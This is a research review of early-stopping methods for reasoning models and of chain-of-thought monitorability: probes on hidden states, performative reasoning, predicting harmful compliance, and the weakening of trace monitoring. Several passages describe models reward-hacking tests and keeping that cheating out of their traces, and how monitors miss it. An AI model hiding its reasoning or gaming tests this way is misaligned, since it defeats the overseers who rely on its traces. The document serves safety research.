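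DEER did well when Mo and colleagues could choose among 14 thresholds. They selected settings on one group of problems, then tested them on two models they had not used for the selection. DEER saved 32.4% of tokens and gained 0.24 points with a 32-billion-parameter model, and saved 26.7% and lost 0.67 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. These figures include the tokens used for trial answers. They come from a version of DEER that submits the trial answer itself, so the model cannot resume reasoning in a new response. A closer copy of the original method lost 4.8 points with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

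For programming, the best evidence comes from PUMA, a method the audit left out. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* reports that PUMA saved 18% to 19% of tokens on LiveCodeBench and lost at most 1.5 points, after its developers raised the redundancy threshold for code from 0.35 to 0.50.

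## What the signals tell someone monitoring the model

A stopping method looks for the point where a model's answer has settled. That point also matters to people who read traces to check how a model reached its answer or to catch harmful behaviour early. If the text still presents options as open long after the answer has settled, it misleads them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

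### One trace read in three ways

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (ICML, 2026) studied performative reasoning, which is text that reads as deliberation although the model's hidden states already encode its final answer with high confidence. They tested two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B, on four-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond. MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad knowledge test, mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond requires several steps of reasoning.

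At points throughout each trace, they predicted the model's final answer, right or wrong, in three ways:

- A probe read the hidden states up to that point.
- Software cut off the reasoning and made the model choose a letter.
- A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer it pointed to, or replied "N/A" if there was no clear sign. Its instructions told it not to solve the question itself.

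On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were right far more often than the reader early in the trace, and the reader caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three were much less accurate at first and improved gradually. One MMLU-Redux question was about the term "New World Order". The probe had more than 90% confidence in option B before the reasoning began. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

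Early decoding also worked better on larger models. Averaged over the whole trace, the best probe predicted the final answer on MMLU-Redux 55% of the time for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 73% for a 32-billion-parameter one and 88% for the full DeepSeek-R1. A large model may simply recall an answer that a small model has to work out.

### Why the probe had to pool many tokens

A probe that read one token at a time predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer only 31.85% of the time, close to chance (about 28%). The successful probe, at 87.98%, combined the hidden states of all the tokens so far. In outline, this kind of probe calculates

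scores = Σ aᵢ W hᵢ, with aᵢ = e^(q·hᵢ) / Σ e^(q·hⱼ)

Here hᵢ is the hidden state of token i, W converts it into a score for each option, and aᵢ is the token's weight. The probe learns both W and q, the list of numbers that determines the weights. Suppose the answer is readable only where the model compares two options, and 200 tokens about something else follow. A probe that reads only the last token would miss the answer, while a pooling probe could still give most of the weight to the comparison. Boppana and colleagues conclude that hidden states carry the answer only at particular tokens.

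The single-token probes described earlier performed an easier task. They read hidden states at chosen places, such as the end of a passage containing an answer, and most predicted whether an answer was right rather than which letter the model would choose.

Pooling makes it harder to tell when the model settled on an answer, because the probe can also use the tokens of the question. The probe did better than chance even while the model was processing the question, so it may partly be detecting a first guess. Boppana and colleagues also trained the same probe on random labels, and it scored 28.24%. This is weak evidence that the real probe doesn't solve the questions itself, since almost any probe trained on random labels would score near chance on new questions.

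### What the gap between probe and reader measures

The paper summarises the mismatch between hidden states and text in one number for each model and benchmark:

| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answers against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

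These numbers compare how fast each method's accuracy rises along the trace. Boppana and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, took its slope in every twentieth of the trace, and averaged the differences between the two slopes. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 95% over a trace, and the reader's from 30% to 90%. The slopes are 0.15 and 0.60, so the gap is 0.45. If the probe instead rises from 45% to 85% and the reader from 30% to 70%, the gap is zero, although the probe is 15 points ahead throughout. The 0.012 for DeepSeek-R1 therefore means that text and hidden states became informative at about the same rate, not that the reader was within 1.2 points of the probe.

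Part of the gap on MMLU-Redux comes from the design of the test. The reader was instructed to reply "N/A" when in doubt, whereas the probe always had to choose a letter and would sometimes be right by luck. The probe was also trained on thousands of labelled traces, and the reader on none. These differences apply to both benchmarks, though, so they can't easily explain why DeepSeek-R1's gap nearly vanished on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between benchmarks is weaker for GPT-OSS, whose gap on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions was still about half as large as on MMLU-Redux.

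### Reversals and shifts in confidence

Gemini also marked the steps where a model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. Boppana and colleagues separated out the traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. With DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, the 215 such traces had 2.0 reversals per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the other 307. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 5.3 and 9.6.

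Reversals were thus about twice as common when the probe was less confident. These rates do not support the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that reversals occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe. The confident traces also probably came from easier questions, where a model has less to reconsider.

The timing was less consistent. With DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were twice as likely in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe as in other ten-step stretches. On GPQA-Diamond, this pattern disappeared for DeepSeek-R1 and reversed for GPT-OSS. Changing the length of the stretch or the size of the shift also changed the results considerably. A reader who sees "wait" in a trace therefore can't assume that the hidden states have just changed.

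Sometimes the model's written reasoning and the probe's prediction change together. On a question about Python, the probe's confidence in option B rose to 90% as DeepSeek-R1 went through the options using the rules of Python 2. At step 38, the model identified the question as being about Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer. A rule that stopped the model at 90% confidence would have returned B before this switch.

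### Two sets of savings

*Reasoning Theater* gives two sets of figures for early stopping. The abstract reports up to 80% fewer tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% fewer on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. In the detailed results for DeepSeek-R1, the reductions are 68% and 50%, with 97% of the original performance retained on each benchmark.

Both can be true because the saving depends on the confidence threshold. The 68% saving comes from stopping at 95% confidence on MMLU-Redux, and the 50% saving comes from stopping at 80% confidence on GPQA-Diamond. On either benchmark, a lower threshold would save more but probably lose more accuracy. The abstract gives no thresholds, so the detailed figures are more useful. If full reasoning were 90% accurate, keeping 97% of that performance would mean an accuracy of about 87%.

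In this test the probe itself supplies the answer, so the model can't resume its reasoning after a forced stop. But the probe can only choose from a fixed set of options, so the method wouldn't work for a proof or a program.

### Whether an early answer is a final one

An answer that a probe decodes early may be only a first guess that later reasoning happens to confirm. This is likely on multiple-choice tests, where a strong model can often pick the right option from memory. If the guess is right, the reasoning leaves it unchanged, and the probe seems to have detected a decision made at the start. The same reasoning might have corrected a wrong guess, as it usually corrected the mistakes that Zhou, Rong and Lin planted in traces.

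*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* forces the model to answer after every sentence of its reasoning and records pᵢ, the probability of the model's preferred answer after sentence i. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest jump, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁. Damaging later text is one way to test whether it matters. Although the study left out questions that the models could answer correctly without reasoning, the boundary typically fell nearer the middle of the trace than the end, including on mathematics and logic problems that weren't multiple choice. Its position depended more on the type of model than on the difficulty of the task. It came after 13% to 23% of the tokens for one Gemma model and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b.

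The researchers then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for AIME 2025 by up to 5 in either direction:

| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, damage before the boundary | Answer unchanged, damage after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The text before the boundary clearly matters more, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. In the first test, the model saw nothing after the boundary, so it had no later steps that might repair the damage. In the second test, heavy damage still changed 28% of the answers, so the later text had some influence.

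A probe may also detect what the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained one probe to predict the final answer and another to predict the next option the text would name. On synthetic puzzles, they read Qwen3.5-4B's hidden state just before it first named a wrong option. The probes predicted that option 96.6% of the time but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, near the chance rate of 18.6%. Accuracy for the final answer was just as low 16 tokens before the model wrote it in its conclusion, but rose to 86% one token before.

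In an exploratory test, Han and colleagues replaced the hidden state before one option with the state from before another. The model then named the second option instead in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% when they replaced nothing.

On MMLU, however, their results support *Reasoning Theater*. A pooling probe on Qwen3-8B predicted the final answer much better than the next option. It was 40 points more accurate than always guessing the most common letter, even before the text had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, so it was not simply solving the questions itself. The puzzles and the MMLU test differed in model, task and type of probe, and an attempt to separate these factors failed because some probes didn't train properly.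 Han and colleagues also failed to find early answers in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but their probe covered only 64 tokens at a time.

Hidden states can also contain information before the model uses it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could read information about carried digits in arithmetic problems, but the model's own answer usually became reliably correct only near the end of the trace. The paper therefore recommends checking whether the model itself ranks the decoded answer above the alternatives and whether it continues to do so.

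Wider tests still find many traces that continue after the answer has settled. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on seven benchmarks. It checked at each step whether the hidden states gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3, and whether that answer had appeared in the text. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, but agreement ranged from 4% to 92% depending on the model and benchmark. In 58% of the mismatches, the text continued while the probability barely moved, and replacing the text of those steps left accuracy almost unchanged. The text check is crude because it counts an answer as reached even if the model only mentions it in a list of options.

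Early decisions can affect actions too. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could sometimes predict whether a model would call an external tool before it wrote any reasoning. Shifting the hidden states along the direction linked to this decision reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The text that followed often justified the new choice, so in these cases the written reasons came after the change they appeared to explain.

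### Predicting unsafe responses

Someone monitoring a model may care more about whether it will comply with a harmful request than about how it will answer a question. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave harmful requests to open-weight reasoning models and tried to predict from the reasoning trace whether the model would refuse. In one example, the model wrote in its trace that the task was illegal, then gave harmful instructions anyway.

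They trained a logistic regression on the hidden state at the end of each sentence. To label a sentence, they cut the trace there, had the model respond, and used an automated judge to decide whether the response was safe. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of responses predicted safe that really were) and recall (the share of safe responses that the method found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

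| Model and set of requests | Best text-based method | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, StrongReject | 52.1 | 69.1 |
| s1.1-7B, SORRY-Bench | 52.0 | 71.1 |
| s1.1-7B, HarmBench | 65.0 | 73.7 |
| s1.1-32B, StrongReject | 66.6 | 75.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, StrongReject | 44.0 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, StrongReject | 52.4 | 58.0 |

The probe had the highest F1 every time. It led less consistently on a measure that covers all possible thresholds, and a text classifier beat it on the Llama model by 61.1 to 54.2. In a smaller test with 60 traces, the probe also beat GPT-4.1 and seven graduate students. Students who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who had seen none, apparently because they had learned to rely on irrelevant features such as length.

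Chan and colleagues also tested how early the probe could predict the response that would follow the complete trace. F1 was about 50 before any reasoning, so the request alone was informative, and rose steadily to 75–80 by the end. They estimate that reliable prediction takes about half the trace. Probes trained only on complete traces made better early predictions than probes trained to predict early, which suggests that the outcome often changes little after the early part of the trace. All the models had been trained mainly on mathematics and science problems without further safety training, and the tests covered only refusals, so other kinds of harm may be harder to predict.

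Monitors that read text do better in newer work. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared them with probes on responses from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model that writes no separate reasoning trace. On complete responses, the text monitors had AUROCs of 0.995 and 0.996, while the probes had 0.965 to 0.982 but used much less computation. As the responses were written, a specialised text monitor caught 94.8% of the harmful ones, typically after 3% of the text. The best probe caught 91.3%, typically after 14% of the text, but it wrongly flagged 1.7% of safe responses, compared with 5.8% for the text monitor.

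The two studies measure different things. Text monitors do well when the harmful content appears in the text, as it does in a response. When a reasoning trace contains both objections and plans, hidden states can be a better guide to what the model will do next.

### The case for monitoring traces, and how it is changing

Korbak and colleagues, a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, gave two reasons for monitoring traces in a 2025 paper. First, a model has to work through long calculations in the written text, so a model that needs extended planning to cause serious harm would have to write some of that planning down. Second, models often write out their intentions even when they don't need to. For example, some traces have included phrases like "Let's hack" before the model exploited a flaw in a test.

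*Reasoning Theater* fits this distinction fairly well. On GPQA-Diamond, where DeepSeek-R1 needed its trace, the text and the hidden states became informative at the same time. On questions that mostly needed recall, the text became informative much later than the hidden states, since nothing forces it to keep pace with them. Korbak and colleagues recommend trace monitoring only as one safeguard among several, because a model can carry out a simple harmful act without writing any reasoning.

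A trace can mislead a monitor even when the model needs it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems with mismatched traces. The models seemed to need their traces on large problems, but a monitor reading those traces would have seen the wrong derivation.

Korbak and colleagues warned that traces might become less informative as training and model designs changed. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* gave some reassurance, since it is hard for a model to hide anything in a trace it can't control. By November, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expected monitoring to become harder, based on two indirect measures: how much a model can do without a trace and how well it can control one. Models that predict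 text better before reasoning training can do more without a trace, and so can models with certain new designs. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its trace. A December post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that better text prediction is linked to reasoning without a trace.

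Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report similar changes in UK AISI's pre-release tests of leading models. Many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Access to hidden states could make up for part of the loss. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested whether monitors could tell when a model had relied on a hint, including in models that reason without readable text. The results depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model reasoned in words.

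### Shortened and summarised traces

Early stopping leaves the text before the stop unchanged, but the monitor loses everything the model would have written afterwards, including second thoughts and part of the justification for the answer. The loss matters less for predicting the response, because the model responds from the same shortened trace that the monitor sees. Chan and colleagues' probe scored about 70 on both short and long traces when predicting the response that immediately followed. If the model resumes its reasoning in the final answer, a monitor that reads only the trace will miss that reasoning.

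Training a model to be brief can make its reasoning text less legible or less complete. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed scoring reasoning traces for legibility (whether a person can follow them) and coverage (whether they contain all the reasoning behind the answer). Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, combined the two into a score from 0 to 4 and trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces. The average score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on GPQA-Diamond, from 3.87 to 3.63 on AIME, and from 3.96 to 3.87 on MMLU-Pro.

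They recovered part of this loss with further training that rewards traces for being informative about the output. For each question x, the model writes n traces, and the reward for trace z with output o is

r = (1/|o|) [log p(o | x, z) − log ((1/n) Σ p(o | x, zₖ))]

where |o| is the length of the output. The reward is high if the output is much more likely after its own trace than after the others. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of three others. The average is 0.35, so the part in square brackets is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the output were equally likely after all four traces, the reward would be zero, because the traces would tell a monitor nothing about which output to expect.

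On GPQA-Diamond, this training recovered 56.3% of the lost score and kept 80.2% of the token saving. It also made cheating easier to detect in a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and keep the cheating out of its trace. A monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating solutions before the training and 37.4% afterwards, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding length alone produced traces of about the same size but raised detection only to 3.9%.

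Outside monitors often have only a summary to read. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models return only summaries, Google's API returns a cryptographic signature with no readable reasoning, and Anthropic's can be set to return the full trace, a summary or neither. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), which describes Claude as returning only a summary, found that the hidden reasoning was about five times as long as the summaries and that some summaries gave the answer early.

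A summary removes most of the evidence about timing. An outsider who sees only the summary can't count reversals or recomputed numbers, or see where an answer first appeared. Even if the summary gives the answer in its first line, the model may have spent most of the trace working it out. If something is missing from the summary, it may be missing from the trace too, or the summarising model may have left it out. Wang and colleagues' method for stopping Claude 3.7 Sonnet from outside would not work either, because it has to read the reasoning as the model writes it. The provider can still monitor the full trace.

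Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether developers should publish full traces. Publishing them could let users spot and report problems, but it might also put pressure on developers to train traces to look safe, which could make the traces less reliable for everyone.
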